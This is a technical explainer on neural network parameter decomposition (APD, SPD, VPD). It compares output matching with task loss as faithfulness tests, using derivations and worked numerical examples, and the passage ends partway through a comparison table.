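# Output matching and task loss as tests of faithfulness in neural network parameter decomposition

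## What is parameter decomposition, and what can "faithful" mean in it?

Parameter decomposition is a way of reverse-engineering a trained neural network by splitting its weights into a sum of simpler parts. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms networks learn. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) began the current line of methods with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). A few months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the method of the same name (SPD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a small but complete language model.

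All three methods decide which parts the network uses on a given input by removing parts and checking whether the output changes. One could instead check whether the network gets worse at its task, and the two tests sometimes give different results. They are harder to distinguish because the literature uses "faithful" for at least three different properties.

### Weights as a vector, and the vector as a sum

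A neural network computes an output $f(x;\theta)$ from an input $x$ by multiplying lists of numbers by matrices and applying simple nonlinear functions in between. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the entries of the matrices, which are called weights. Listing all the trained weights in one row represents the whole network as a single vector $\theta^*$, a point in a space with one dimension per weight.

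The parameter vector doesn't divide into parts in any obvious way. Individual neurons are poor candidates, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single computation can spread over many neurons, several attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text) or more than one layer. Most earlier work therefore looked for structure in the activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces while it runs. Braun and colleagues argue for decomposing the weights instead. Gradient descent, the training procedure, encodes whatever the network learns in the parameter vector, so parameter space is a natural place to look for mechanisms. The full vector implements everything the network does and the zero vector implements nothing, and the vector for a single mechanism should lie somewhere between them.

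Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that one vector in weight space holds this fact, however many neurons and layers the vector spans. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact. On all other inputs, setting the weights to zero along it should not change the output.

A toy case makes this concrete. Take a network that only multiplies a pair of numbers by one matrix, and split the matrix in two:

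$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

As a vector, the weights are $(1,2,2,1)$. For the input $(1,1)$, the left-hand piece produces the whole output, $(3,3)$, and the right-hand piece contributes $(0,0)$. For the input $(1,-1)$, the right-hand piece produces the whole output, $(-1,1)$. The left-hand piece responds to the sum of the input's two coordinates and the right-hand piece to their difference. Splitting the matrix into its four entries would also give pieces that sum to it, but producing either output would require all four.

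### The three aims

Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to $\theta^*$, so a method needs some way to prefer one set over another. Braun and colleagues start from the minimum description length principle, on which the best account of some data is the shortest one, and derive three aims:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the weights of the target model (the trained network under study), $\theta^*=\sum_c P_c$.
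- Minimality: as few components as possible replicate the network's behaviour on any given input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible. In practice it should touch few weight matrices and have low rank in each. A rank-one matrix, like either piece in the toy case, reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output.

Each aim rules out a trivial decomposition that the other two would allow. Treating the entire network as a single component satisfies the requirement on the sum and uses only one component per input, but that component is as complicated as the network it should explain. Treating every weight as its own component gives simple components that add up to the network, but nearly every input then needs a huge number of them. Without the requirement on the sum, the components could come from a different network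 that happens to behave the same way. The aims also conflict with each other, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey note that in practice one decides how much each of them counts and minimises the total.

One can check faithfulness, as this list defines it, from the weights alone, without running the network on any data. The choice between output matching and task loss arises under minimality, which requires a definition of what it means to "replicate the network's behaviour".

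The experiment behind that phrase is ablation: removing a component from the weights, wholly or in part, for a given input. One gives every component a multiplier $m_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 and runs the network with the weights

$$\kappa(x)=\sum_c m_c(x)\,P_c .$$

A multiplier of 1 keeps the component, 0 deletes it, and 0.3 leaves three tenths of it. In the toy case, the output on the input $(1,1)$ stays at $(3,3)$ for any multiplier on the difference piece.

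### Three properties that share a word

*Parameter faithfulness* is the requirement that the components sum to the target weights. It is measured by the mean squared error between the entries of that sum and those of the target weights.

Squared error on weights is a demanding measure because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 1, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by 6. A second network multiplies by 2, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by 3. Their outputs agree on every input, but the mean squared error between their weight vectors, $(1,6)$ and $(2,3)$, is $(1^2+3^2)/2=5$. Components that sum to $(2,3)$ would reproduce the first network's outputs exactly but fail as a decomposition of it. Real networks also have many such equivalent weights. For example, two of the weight matrices in an attention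 head affect the output only through their product, so many pairs of matrices give the same output.

Braun and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote that separates their criterion from the "behavioral faithfulness" of circuits. If the components sum to the original weights, the network must behave like the original when all of them are switched on. Matching behavior doesn't imply that the components sum to the original weights, so they call their own criterion stricter. But parameter faithfulness alone doesn't guarantee anything about the network's output when some components are removed.

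The circuits sense of "faithful" comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Their score was the gap between the model's raw preference for the right name (Mary) and the wrong one (John), averaged over many such sentences. They called a circuit faithful if its score was close to the full model's. The full model scored 3.56, and their circuit fell short by 0.46, or 13%.

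Two networks can have equal averages on such a score and still disagree on every single sentence, so this is a much looser comparison than it sounds. Later circuit papers use the word more broadly. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, or *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) in full, 

defines faithfulness as the share of the full model's task performance that a circuit recovers, while insisting that the ideal circuit replicates the model and need not score best on the task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) admits either a difference in scores or a direct comparison of the two outputs. So within the circuits literature "faithful" already covers comparisons of performance and comparisons of output.

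*Output matching* is the requirement that the ablated network give nearly the same output as the target model, whether or not that output is correct. In its plain form, it tests one ablated network per input, made by keeping the components that seem to matter and deleting the rest. Braun and colleagues show in an appendix that this form is too weak, even together with parameter faithfulness. Suppose someone trains separate expert networks, each good at one of the target model's tasks but none built like the target model inside. They make each expert a component, then add a last component equal to the target weights minus the sum of the experts' weights. The components now sum exactly to the target weights, and on each input a single expert reproduces the target model's behaviour, but the decomposition does not explain how the target model works.

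*Mechanistic faithfulness* closes that gap by requiring the same output under every permitted ablation. If the unused components play no part, then removing any combination of them, fully or partly, should not change the output. The expert networks fail this test because switching the leftover component halfway back on ruins the output.

The toy matrix gives a numerical example. Adding two components, one with a 5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere and the other its exact negative, leaves the sum unchanged. On the input $(1,1)$, deleting both still gives $(3,3)$, so both look idle under a test that deletes everything unneeded at once. But deleting only the positive one changes the output to $(-2,3)$. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss such a cancelling pair in the VPD paper and count both components as causally important, since neither can be removed without the other.

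The VPD paper uses "parameter-faithful" for what APD and SPD call faithfulness. It calls a decomposition "mechanistically faithful" if every subset of components containing the causally important ones suffices to compute the output. The APD appendix and SPD already require ablation in any combination, but without that name. Usage remains mixed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) uses "faithfulness" to mean that the components sum to the original weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, list summing to the original weights and preserving the output as separate requirements, and use "mechanistically faithful" for the behaviour under ablation.

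### Comparing with the model or with the labels

Every version of output matching needs a measure of how far apart two outputs are, and the task loss needs a measure of how far an output is from the right answer. One small case serves for all of them. A language model reads "The sky is", and somebody then ablates a component:

| Next token | Target model | Ablated network |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
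| clear | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Squared error adds up the squared differences between two lists of numbers, $\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$, where $p$ is the target model's output and $q$ the ablated network's. Here it is $0+0.09+0.09=0.18$. (Some papers divide by the length of the list, which gives 0.06.)

Cross-entropy, $H(r,q)=-\sum_i r_i\ln q_i$, measures how badly a prediction $q$ does against a reference distribution $r$. When the reference is a label, a single correct token $y$, this reduces to $-\ln q(y)$. If the text continues with "blue", both networks score $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.693$ nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits (McAllester, 2023, *Some Information Theory*), so the loss is one bit. The task loss of a language model is this cross-entropy with the label, averaged over many positions in many texts. For networks that predict quantities, the task loss is more often a squared error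 against the correct values.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, and is zero only when the two are equal. In the example it is $0.4\ln 4+0.1\ln\tfrac14\approx 0.416$ nats. *Cross entropy and KL divergence* explains that cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the reference distribution, which the prediction cannot affect. The important choice is therefore which distribution to use as the reference.

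That gives the two criteria, in one line each:

- Output matching: compare the ablated network with the target model, and require $D\big(f(x;\theta^*),f(x;\kappa(x))\big)\approx 0$, where $D$ is KL divergence or squared error.
- Task-loss criterion: compare the ablated network with the labels, and require that its task loss be no higher than the target model's or, in a stricter version, that it be the same.

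With "blue" as the label, the ablation in the table passes both versions of the task-loss criterion but fails output matching. The network now assigns "green" four times its original probability, yet the loss is unchanged. If the label were "clear", the loss would rise from 0.92 to 2.30 nats, and if it were "green", the loss would fall by the same amount. Over a whole dataset, such increases and decreases can cancel, leaving the average loss unchanged even though the network's outputs have changed.

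Neither criterion needs a person to specify the behaviour of interest. Vigouroux and Sharkey see an advantage over circuit discovery in their method because the user supplies only inputs, with no behavioural metric. A task-loss test would share most of that advantage for a language model, since the next token in the text already serves as the label.

### Directions that leave the loss alone

Output matching and task loss can disagree about which directions in weight space are flat. A direction is flat for a quantity if moving the weights along it does not change that quantity. A direction that is flat for the output on every input is also flat for the task loss, because the loss depends on the weights only through the output. The reverse does not hold. For example, a small shift in the weights that moves probability from "clear" to "green" and keeps "blue" at 0.5 changes the output but leaves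 the loss on that input unchanged, at least to a first approximation.

The problem came up before APD existed. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to count how many ways one can change a network's weights while it goes on computing the same function. The standard tool for this, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures the region of weights with equally low training loss. They objected that, unless the network's loss is already optimal, this region can contain different functions that merely do equally well on average. Their replacement, the behavioral loss, drops the labels and compares outputs with those of the original network:

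$$L_B(\theta\,|\,\theta^*)=\frac1n\sum_{x}\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

This is output matching written as a loss function. For language models, they suggest KL divergence instead of squared error. Zero behavioral loss is a stricter requirement than equal training loss.

However, they did not want to preserve every detail of the output. Their example is a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Removing some parts of that network improves its loss on the task, possibly because training stopped before it had removed them. In their view, two such networks should count as computing the same function, up to noise, if they behave alike once those parts are gone. Under exact output matching, the two networks would count as different, and the task loss is needed to identify which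 parts are noise.

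## How do APD, SPD and VPD test whether the output is preserved?

All three methods train their components to match the target model's output rather than the correct answer. The target model was trained with labels, but decomposing it requires only inputs.

The comparison determines which components count as used, and it also supplies the gradients that reshape the components during training, so the choice of reference affects what they become. Braun and colleagues trained a toy network to output $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When one input is 1 and the others are 0, the correct output for that input is 2, but the network produces about 1.6. APD trains the active components to reproduce the 1.6. If the reference were the labels instead, training would pull the active components towards 2, and only the separate requirement that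 all components sum to the target weights would counteract this.

The methods differ mainly in how they choose the ablations.

### APD: rank the components, then run the top few

In APD, every component is a parameter vector with one entry for each weight of the target model. Training repeats two steps on batches of inputs.

The first step estimates how much each component matters to the output. An exact answer would take a forward pass for every combination of ablations, so Braun and colleagues use gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to the weights gives the rate at which that output changes as each weight changes. Multiplying it by a component's entries and adding up gives an estimate of how far the output would move if one removed the component. APD does this for each of the $d$ outputs and takes the root mean square:

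$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x;\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

Here $i$ runs over all the weights. A component gets a high attribution if it moves any output far in either direction.

This formula already contains a small output-matching test. If the gradient estimate were exact, $A_c(x)^2$ would equal the mean squared error between the target model's output and its output without $P_c$. APD doesn't take the gradient of that error directly, because the error is at its minimum of zero at the unablated weights, so its gradient there is zero for every component.

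APD needs a separate backward pass for each output, because a backward pass gives the gradient of only one number at a time. The compute is manageable for a toy network with 100 outputs. But the language model that VPD later decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so APD would need 50,277 backward passes for a single next-token prediction.

The task loss $L$ is a single number, so attributing it to the components would take one backward pass. The chain rule shows what that shortcut discards:

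$$\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}P_{c,i}=\sum_{o=1}^{d}\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_o}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o}{\partial\theta_i}P_{c,i}\Big)$$

The terms in brackets are the same per-output effects as in APD. Each effect is weighted by the loss's sensitivity to that output, and the weighted effects are added with their signs. Effects can therefore cancel, and outputs that don't affect the loss for the given label contribute nothing.

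In the "sky" example, removing a component might move 0.3 of probability from "clear" to "green". With probabilities as the outputs, the per-output effects are then 0, −0.3 and +0.3, and their root mean square is 0.24. If the text continues with "blue", the loss depends only on the probability of "blue", so the component's loss attribution is zero. If the text continues with "green", the component appears harmful. The attribution changes with the next word, although the network did the same computation in both cases.

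Saving compute is not a good enough reason on its own to prefer the loss, however. Braun and colleagues suggest in a footnote that random sampling might let APD use only one backward pass. The standard method, which needs no labels, is to multiply each output by a random sign, add the results and take the gradient of the total. The square of the attribution computed from this gradient equals, on average, the sum of the squared per-output effects, because the cross terms cancel.

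The second step selects components and compares outputs. APD keeps the highest attributions across a whole batch, a procedure called batch top-k. With $k=1.28$ and a batch of 2,048 inputs, for example, it keeps 2,621 components in total, so one input may get several and another none. It then runs the network on the sum of the selected components and computes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}(x)=D\Big(f(x;\theta^*),\,f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_c s_c(x)P_c\big)\Big),\qquad s_c(x)\in\{0,1\},$$

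where $D$ is a distance such as squared error or KL divergence. Minimising this trains the selected components to reproduce the target model's output by themselves.

APD tests a single ablation per input, in which every component is either fully present or fully absent. Checking every partial ablation is intractable, so Braun and colleagues use the attributions to estimate whether partial ablations would preserve the output.

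In two of their toy models, they also compare some hidden activations, because components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation. This comparison goes beyond output matching but still uses no labels. They don't want to match hidden activations everywhere, because unused components may add noise that a later nonlinearity filters out. They leave the right balance as an open problem.

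A further penalty keeps the components simple. It is meant to reduce the total rank of the matrices in each active component, where a matrix's rank is the number of independent directions along which it acts. Rank has no useful gradient, so APD instead uses the Schatten norm, which adds up powers of the matrix's singular values (the strengths with which it acts along those directions). With the power $p=0.9$, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, while a rank-one matrix with singular values $\sqrt2$ and 0 has a penalty of about 1.37, even though the squared singular values sum to 2 in both cases.

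The full loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{APD}}=\Big\lVert\theta^*-\sum_cP_c\Big\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p ,$$

where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$. In one toy model with 40 inputs, the coefficients were $\beta=10$ and $\alpha=20$. Of the three terms, only the middle one measures how the network behaves. Braun and colleagues also tried to do without the top-k step by penalising the attributions directly, but this worked less well, for reasons they don't know.

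### SPD: predict how far each piece can shrink

APD's full-size components use a lot of memory, someone has to guess $k$ in advance, and gradient attributions are often poor estimates of an ablation's effect. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues change the method on all three points but still compare outputs.

They first break each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top .$$

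Each subcomponent reads along $V_c^l$ and writes along $U_c^l$. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but the two vectors that define one of its subcomponents have only 3,840 in total. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so it can hold more mechanisms than dimensions. Mechanisms that span several directions or layers have to be assembled afterwards by grouping subcomponents that tend to be important together.

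SPD replaces the gradient attribution with a learned prediction, the causal importance $g$. Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent causally important on an input if the network needs it to compute the output for that input, and unimportant to the extent that ablating it leaves the output unchanged. For each subcomponent, a separate, very small neural network predicts $g$ from the subcomponent's "inner activation" alone, which is the product of $V_c^l$ with the activations arriving at the matrix. SPD clamps the result between 0 and 1.

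The importance then sets a lower limit on the ablation. SPD draws a random number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r .$$

If $g=1$, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent is left unchanged. If $g=0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. There is no top-k selection, because the number of important subcomponents can vary from input to input.

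With the masked matrices $W'(r)$ in place, SPD compares outputs:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x;W'(r^{(s)})),\,f(x;W)\big).$$

The sum runs over $S$ random draws, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per training step was enough. Over many steps, the draws sample from the whole range of partial ablations that the importances allow, whereas APD tests only one.

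Because masking every matrix at once makes this loss noisy, SPD adds a layerwise version:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{layerwise}}=\frac1{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x;W^1,\dots,W'^{\,l}(r^{l,(s)}),\dots,W^L),\,f(x;W)\big).$$

The layerwise reconstruction loss masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Despite its name, it compares the network's final outputs, not the outputs of individual layers.

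These two losses would be perfectly satisfied if every importance were 1, since then nothing is ever ablated. A penalty on the importances removes that solution, and the full loss becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_{l,c}|g^l_c(x)|^p ,$$

where the first term measures parameter faithfulness. Gradients flow back through the masks. When shrinking a subcomponent disturbs the output, the comparison pushes its importance up, while the penalty always pushes it down. In practice, then, "unimportant" means that ablating a subcomponent disturbs the output by less than keeping it would cost, and the exchange rate is a coefficient that the user picks.

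The exponent $p$ in SPD can be larger than 1, which would be a bad idea in many other sparsity methods. With $p=2$ in those methods, an activation of 1 has a penalty of 1, but splitting it into two activations of 0.5 reduces the total penalty to 0.5, even if the split is pointless. If SPD splits an important subcomponent in two, the network still needs both halves, so both keep an importance near 1 and the penalty doubles.

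### VPD: search for the worst permitted ablation

VPD applies SPD's subcomponents and masks to a language model. In their April 2026 report, Bushnaq and colleagues use KL divergence for every comparison of outputs, always with the target model's full probability distribution over next tokens as the reference.

VPD's importance predictor is much larger than SPD's. The same subcomponent may matter at one position in a text and not at the next, so VPD predicts an importance for every subcomponent at every position. A shared transformer takes the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices and outputs 38,912 importances per position. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this transformer has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

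The importance predictor also reads the text in both directions. This makes sense because an ablation at one position can change the outputs at later positions, by an amount that depends on the words in between. The activations at later positions therefore give the predictor information about the next token, which would be the label in a task-loss test. But the predictor uses that token only as context for predicting importances. The loss still compares the ablated network's outputs with the target model's and does not measure whether either predicted the token.

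**The Delta-component.** SPD's subcomponents add up to the target weights only approximately. VPD turns the leftover into a component of its own, one for each matrix:

$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_cU_c^l(V_c^l)^\top .$$

By definition, the regular subcomponents and the leftover $\Delta^l$ sum exactly to the target weights. VPD fixes the importance of $\Delta^l$ at 0, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the output has to be preserved at all of them. Anything in $\Delta^l$ that affects the output therefore raises the loss until training moves it into a regular subcomponent.

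Without this rule, the leftover could hide complicated mechanisms, because it can have any rank. The output comparison is never perfect in practice, and VPD also penalizes the squared size of $\Delta^l$. This penalty applies to every leftover weight, including those that have no effect on the output.

VPD merges SPD's two stochastic losses into one. At each position, it picks a random number of the 24 matrices, from one to all of them, and masks only those. This covers the layerwise and all-at-once cases and everything in between, and requires only one forward pass.

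It then adds a second comparison in which an optimiser chooses the masks:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_{r\in[0,1]}\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b;W),\,f(x_b;W'_b(r))\big),$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in the batch. The optimiser works by gradient ascent: it moves the numbers $r$ in whatever direction increases the KL divergence, then clips them back to between 0 and 1. The formula for the masks stays the same, so a subcomponent with importance 1 remains out of reach, and the search can damage the output only through subcomponents that VPD has declared wholly or partly unimportant. In the web version of the report, Bushnaq and colleagues describe random and adversarial sampling as two approximations to checking every possible partial ablation.

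Finding the true maximum for each batch would take too long. During training, VPD instead keeps one set of numbers $r$, with separate values for each place in the batch and each position in the text. It carries $r$ over from batch to batch and updates it three times per training step. For evaluation, it starts afresh on each batch, takes more steps, and uses the same values for every text in the batch. Sharing values stops the optimiser from exploiting interference noise specific to one text, which Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count as a defect.

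**The frequency penalty.** Rank one doesn't guarantee that a subcomponent does only one job. Suppose a subcomponent serves two unrelated circuits, each of which the network uses at four positions in a batch. Splitting it in two wouldn't reduce the importance penalty, which charges for eight uses either way. VPD therefore adds a charge that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. Leaving out the averaging over positions, it is

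$$\sum_{l,c}n_c^l\,\log_2(1+n_c^l),\qquad n_c^l=\sum_{b,t}|g^l_{b,t,c}|^p ,$$

where $n_c^l$ is roughly the number of positions in the batch at which the subcomponent matters. The combined subcomponent costs $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$, and the two separate ones cost $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this form largely by trial and error, but they also give a rationale that depends on output matching. A subcomponent stored with $b$ bits of precision carries a rounding error proportional to $2^{-b}$. If each position that uses the subcomponent adds KL divergence in proportion to the $k$-th power of that error, then $n$ such positions add an amount proportional to $n\,2^{-kb}$. Keeping the total below a fixed limit requires $b$ to grow as $\frac1k\log_2 n$, so a subcomponent used more often needs a more precise description to keep the outputs equally close.

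The complete objective, with the coefficients of the main run, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPD}}=0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}}+2\!\times\!10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}+10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}+10^{7}\,\mathcal L_{\Delta}.$$

The last coefficient is very large because it multiplies a very small quantity, the mean squared leftover per weight, which was about $2.4\times10^{-6}$ at the end of training. The exponent $p$ in the two sparsity penalties falls from 2 to 0.4 over the run, so the optimisation starts with an easier problem and the penalties end up closer to a count of the important subcomponents.

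### One forward pass in numbers

Suppose a language model has read "The sky is" and three subcomponents of its last matrix produce the raw scores, called logits, for the next token. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. On this input the subcomponents contribute:

| Subcomponent | Importance $g$ | blue | clear | green | Permitted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
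| 1 | 1 | 1.61 | 1.09 | 0 | 1 only |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The logits add up to 1.61, 1.39 and 0, which gives the familiar probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. (A Delta-component would be a fourth row with the same permitted masks as the third.)

Since the first mask is fixed, each forward pass depends on two random numbers, $r_2$ and $r_3$. If both are 0.5, the second mask is $0.3+0.7\times0.5=0.65$ and the third is 0.5. The logit for "clear" becomes $1.09+0.65\times0.40-0.5\times0.10=1.30$. Four choices show the range:

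| $r_2,\ r_3$ | Masks | Logit for "clear" | KL divergence from target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.65, 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.0010 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0.3, 0 | 1.21 | 0.0038 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0.3, 1 | 1.11 | 0.0092 |

SPD would randomly sample an ablation like the one in the second row and train on its loss. VPD would do that too, and would also search for the worst case, shown in the last row. The third row ablates as much as the importances allow, but it is not the worst case because the second and third subcomponents push "clear" in opposite directions, so the effects of removing them partly cancel.

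With the logits as outputs, APD's attributions for the same three components are 1.12, 0.23 and 0.06. If APD selects only the top component for this input, it deletes the other two, which lowers the logit for "clear" to 1.09 and gives a KL divergence of 0.0106. APD doesn't test the combinations between keeping all three components and keeping only the top one.

Training would keep raising the importance past 0.3, because the penalty for doing so is much smaller than the reduction in loss. Raising the importance from 0 to 0.3 lowers the loss under the worst permitted ablation from 0.0186 to 0.0092 nats, a reduction of about 0.0047 after multiplying by VPD's coefficient of 0.5. The importance penalty adds only $2\times10^{-4}\times0.3^{0.4}\approx0.0001$.

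Suppose the text continues with "blue". In the last row of the table, the ablation raises the probability of "blue" from 0.50 to 0.55, which lowers the task loss at this position by 0.10 nats. VPD penalises this ablation most heavily, even though it improves the prediction by the measure on which the language model was trained.

### Did the authors argue for output matching?

The APD, SPD and VPD papers mostly take output matching for granted as the test. Braun and colleagues introduce the distance between the original and decomposed models' outputs in the APD paper without discussing task loss as an alternative, and Bushnaq and colleagues use the same comparison in the method sections of the SPD and VPD papers. The VPD paper also uses cross-entropy against the real next token, but only to score the finished decomposition, not as a training loss.

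The closest thing to a justification is the description-length calculation behind APD. Braun and colleagues want the shortest account of the network's behaviour on each input. Naming one component out of $C$ takes $\log_2 C$ bits. Recording its attribution takes a further $\alpha$ bits, the precision allowed for a single attribution, and a component of higher rank pays this once for each unit of rank in its matrices. The ideal cost is then

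$$\sum_c\lVert A_c(x)\rVert_0\Big(\log_2C+\alpha\sum_l\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big),$$

where $\lVert A_c(x)\rVert_0$ is 1 if the component has any effect on the output and 0 otherwise. With 100 components, for instance, each name costs about 6.6 bits. The thing to be described is what the network does, including its mistakes, and an account that scored well on the labels while getting the network's outputs wrong would describe something else. This reasoning favours output matching, though Braun and colleagues never direct it against the task loss.

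In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq, Mendel and others argued explicitly against using the training loss because different functions can reach the same average loss. Bushnaq and Mendel also co-wrote the APD paper, which names research on degeneracy in the loss landscape as a direct inspiration. The earlier reasoning seems likely to have carried over, but none of the method descriptions mentions it.

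Braun and colleagues suspect that in their toy model of superposition, matching the output led components to absorb small pieces of one another to reproduce interference noise. Bushnaq and colleagues restrict VPD's adversarial search for a similar reason. Both groups would prefer a decomposition to ignore part of the target model's output, and a task-loss test might sometimes ignore it. VPD still uses the target model's output as the reference, but limits which ablations the optimiser can find.

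## When do output matching and task loss give the same verdict?

If an ablation leaves the output unchanged, the task loss is unchanged too, and the ablation passes both tests. An ablation that changes the output may raise the task loss, lower it or leave it unchanged. For squared error and cross-entropy, the change in task loss is exactly the sum of the output-matching distance and a term that depends on the target model's own error. This second term accounts for every disagreement between the two tests.

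### Splitting the change in loss

Take squared error first. Write $f^*$ for the target model's output on one input, $f'$ for the ablated network's output and $y$ for the correct answer. Expanding the squares gives

$$\lVert f'-y\rVert^2-\lVert f^*-y\rVert^2=\lVert f'-f^*\rVert^2+2\,(f'-f^*)\cdot(f^*-y).$$

The left-hand side is the change in task loss. The first term on the right is the squared change in output, which output matching keeps small. The second term multiplies the change in output by the target model's own error. It is negative when the ablation moves the output towards the correct answer and positive when it moves the output away.

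The APD toy network that outputs 1.6 where the correct answer is 2 has an error of −0.4 on that output. If an ablation raises the output to 1.7, the squared change in output is 0.01 and the second term is $2\times0.1\times(-0.4)=-0.08$, so the loss falls by 0.07. An ablation that lowers the output to 1.5 has the same squared change, but the loss rises by 0.09. Output matching gives these two ablations the same score. If an ablation raises the output to 2.4, the terms are 0.64 and −0.64, which cancel. The output is now as far above the correct answer as it was below it, so the loss is the same even though the output has grown by half.

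Under squared error, the outputs with the same loss as the target model form a sphere around the correct answer, and the outputs with lower loss lie inside it. The target model's output is on this sphere, and output matching accepts a small ball around that output. A change in output changes the loss by the squared size of the change, plus a term whose magnitude is at most twice the size of the change times the size of the target model's error. A small enough change in output therefore guarantees a small change in loss, but the guarantee is weaker where the target model's error is large.

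For cross-entropy, let $p$ be the target model's distribution over next tokens, $q$ the ablated network's, and $r$ the distribution of tokens that really follow this input. The change in task loss is $\sum_y r(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. Adding and subtracting the same sum with $p$ in place of $r$ gives

$$H(r,q)-H(r,p)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\sum_y\big(r(y)-p(y)\big)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

For a single label $y$, $r$ puts all its weight on that token, and the left-hand side is just $\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$.

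This identity has the same form as the squared-error identity, as we can see by writing its second term in logits. A log-probability equals the logit minus a normalising constant, and the constants drop out of the second term because $r$ and $p$ both sum to 1. If $z^*$ and $z'$ are the logits before and after the ablation, the second term equals $(z'-z^*)\cdot(p-r)$, which is again the change in output times the target model's error.

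The KL divergence in the first term is the average of $\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ over tokens $y$ drawn from $p$. This equals the average rise in task loss when the labels are sampled from the target model's predictions, so output matching by KL divergence is in effect a task-loss test that uses these samples instead of the real labels.

### Three ablations that divide the criteria

Three small cases show how far the criteria can diverge on a single input (all losses are in nats):

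| Target model | Ablated network | Correct token | KL divergence | Second term | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | first | 0.220 | −0.220 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | first | 0.105 | −0.392 | −0.288 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.9999, 0.0001) | second | 0.0014 | 2.301 | 2.303 |

The first row is a swap between two wrong tokens, as in the "sky" example, and the loss stays at 0.511. In the second row, the ablated network is more confident in the correct token, and the loss falls from 0.511 to 0.223. This ablation passes the task-loss test if only a rise in loss counts as failure, but fails if any change does. Output matching also rejects it unless the tolerance is at least 0.105.

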